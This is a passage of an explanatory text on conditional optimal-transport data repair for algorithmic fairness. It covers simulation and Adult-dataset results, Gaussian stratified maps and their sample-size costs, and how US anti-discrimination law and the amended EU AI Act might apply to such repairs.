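In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten respond to this objection by repairing the data separately for each value of an unprotected attribute U, such as having a college education. After the repair, the features have the same distribution in both groups among graduates, and also among non-graduates. They leave the difference in graduation rates alone because they attribute it to society rather than to the model. The follow-up, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), distinguishes illegal differences, which come from the protected attribute, from explainable ones.

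Conditional repair doesn't guarantee demographic parity. For example, if 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are graduates, and repaired scores in both groups follow N(62, 6²) for graduates and N(52, 6²) for everyone else, a pass mark of 60 admits 20% of group 0 and 36% of group 1. Langbridge and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient for statistical parity, but that is true only if U, here graduate status, has the same distribution in both groups. Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on why a smaller share of group 0 has degrees, which can't be determined from the data.

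The method first takes a small labelled sample, smooths the distribution of each feature within each combination of U and group, and computes transport plans to the halfway barycentre on a grid of values. It then repairs the rest of the data, called the archive, by rounding each value at random to a neighbouring grid point and drawing its destination at random from the plan. Two people with identical data can therefore get different repaired values. The method also relies on the assumption that the archive's group labels are known or can be estimated with little error, which the previous examples suggest is risky.

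The measure of remaining dependence on group was a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily samples from two distributions can be told apart, averaged over the values of U. In a simulation with two normal features, 500 labelled people and 5,000 in the archive, the repair lowered the estimated divergence from about 7.4 to 0.09 in the labelled sample and from about 6.3 to 0.4 in the archive. The exact population value before repair is 0.5 per feature, so the estimates are far off and only comparisons between them are very informative. The results levelled off at about 500 labelled people and 30 grid points.

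On the Adult data, the groups were men and women, U indicated whether a person had a college education, and the features were age and weekly working hours. The experiment used 10,000 labelled people to repair the data of 35,222 others.

| Repair | Age, labelled | Hours, labelled | Age, archive | Hours, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| Langbridge and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
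| Del Barrio and colleagues | 0.20 | 2.13 | – | – |

In the archive, the gain is real for hours and modest for age. The method of Del Barrio and colleagues has no archive result because it only repairs people in the sample. Langbridge and colleagues repair one feature at a time, so differences between the groups in how features correlate remain. Their measure is also computed one feature at a time, so it would not detect these differences.

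The follow-up claims that conditional repair changes the data less than full alignment does. This is often true, but not in the simulation above. There, group 0 lies one unit below group 1 on each feature when U = 0 and one unit above it when U = 1, so the differences partly cancel in the whole population. Conditional repair moves everyone by 0.5 on each feature, an average squared move of 0.25. Aligning the whole groups one feature at a time would require an average squared move of only about 0.09.

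#### The Gaussian version and its sample size

The Gaussian map adapts easily. For each stratum u (a set of people who share a value of U), compute each group's mean μ and covariance within the stratum, find the barycentre of the groups there, and apply

x ↦ m_u + A_{u,s}(x − μ_{u,s})

to members of group s, where m_u is the mean of the barycentre and A_{u,s} is the matrix that carries the group's covariance in that stratum to the barycentre's. Unlike the method of Langbridge and colleagues, this also aligns the correlations. It is deterministic, so equal people in the same group and stratum stay equal.

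Stratifying requires more data, because splitting a group into k equal strata multiplies the relative error of the map by about √k. In the earlier calculation with 100 features, going from one group of 1,000 to five strata of 200 would raise the average variance of a repaired feature from 1.11 to 2.03, when the correct value is 1. The smallest cell matters most, and it is usually the minority within a rare category. In the simulation of Langbridge and colleagues, the 500 labelled people include only about 25 in the smallest combination of group and U.

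If each group's covariance is about the same in every stratum, an analyst can estimate one covariance per group, using its members' deviations from the group's mean in their stratum, and let only the means vary by stratum. With 200 people in a stratum, the error in each mean is about 0.07 standard deviations, which is tolerable. If the covariances vary, this leaves part of the difference unrepaired. A continuous attribute such as years of experience must first be cut into intervals, with the same trade-off between wide and narrow intervals as in repair by estimated ability.

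### What the legal texts say

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 added section 703(l) to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination. Section 703(l) makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, promotion and the referral of candidates. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which public employment offices reported an applicant's percentile within their own racial group. Quantile repair uses the same within-group ranking as one of its steps.

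**Ricci v. DeStefano (2009).** New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was racial discrimination. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not go further and discard the test to get a preferred racial result. It also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Xu and Strohmer cite Ricci as a case in which the Court struck down a decision based on a test with racially uneven results, but the Court ruled against the city for refusing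 to use the test.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. In its view, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and a plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. In December 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the 80% rule,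 according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provision that Congress added in 1991, and an opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts.

The EU AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or religion, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission is now in a new Article 4a, which keeps the words "strictly necessary" (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The main safeguards, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are that synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient for the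 purpose, and that the holder must limit reuse of the sensitive data, keep them secure and delete them once the bias has been corrected. The amendment also extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Zhou and Mareček, writing before the change, described a narrower rule, under which developers could collect such data in supervised regulatory sandboxes to audit their systems but not to train them.

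### How the texts might apply to feature repair

None of these texts mentions optimal transport, and what follows is a reading of them that no court has tested.

In US hiring, section 703(l) appears to forbid repairing a test score by race or sex. It also names separate cutoffs, so using those instead would not help. Repairing a whole table jointly raises the same problem if one of its columns is a test result. The provision doesn't apply on its face to columns such as years of experience, but a group-aware map still treats two applicants with the same record differently because of their race, which the general ban on disparate treatment addresses. To defend this under Ricci, an employer would need strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and current federal policy makes that liability harder to establish.

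An employer could repair only the training data and leave applicants' features unchanged. Its decisions would not use any applicant's race, but parity would no longer be guaranteed because the model would receive unaligned features. Group-blind repair is harder to classify legally. It treats identical records the same way, like a test that an employer designs in advance, but its designer chose the rule with race in mind. FAUST-U also works without the group label, but it computes how strongly the features indicate a person's group, and a court might see that as using race indirectly.

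In the EU, the data protection rule in Article 4a sets out when an organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias, while equality law governs whether the correction may treat people differently. Sex and age are not among the sensitive categories, so repairs between men and women or between age groups fall under the ordinary rules on personal data. The duty to delete sensitive data is easier to meet with a group-blind map or FAUST-U, which need the labels only during fitting. A group-aware Gaussian map needs the label of every new person, so an organisation would have to keep collecting sensitive data for as long as it used the map, and show each time that this was necessary.
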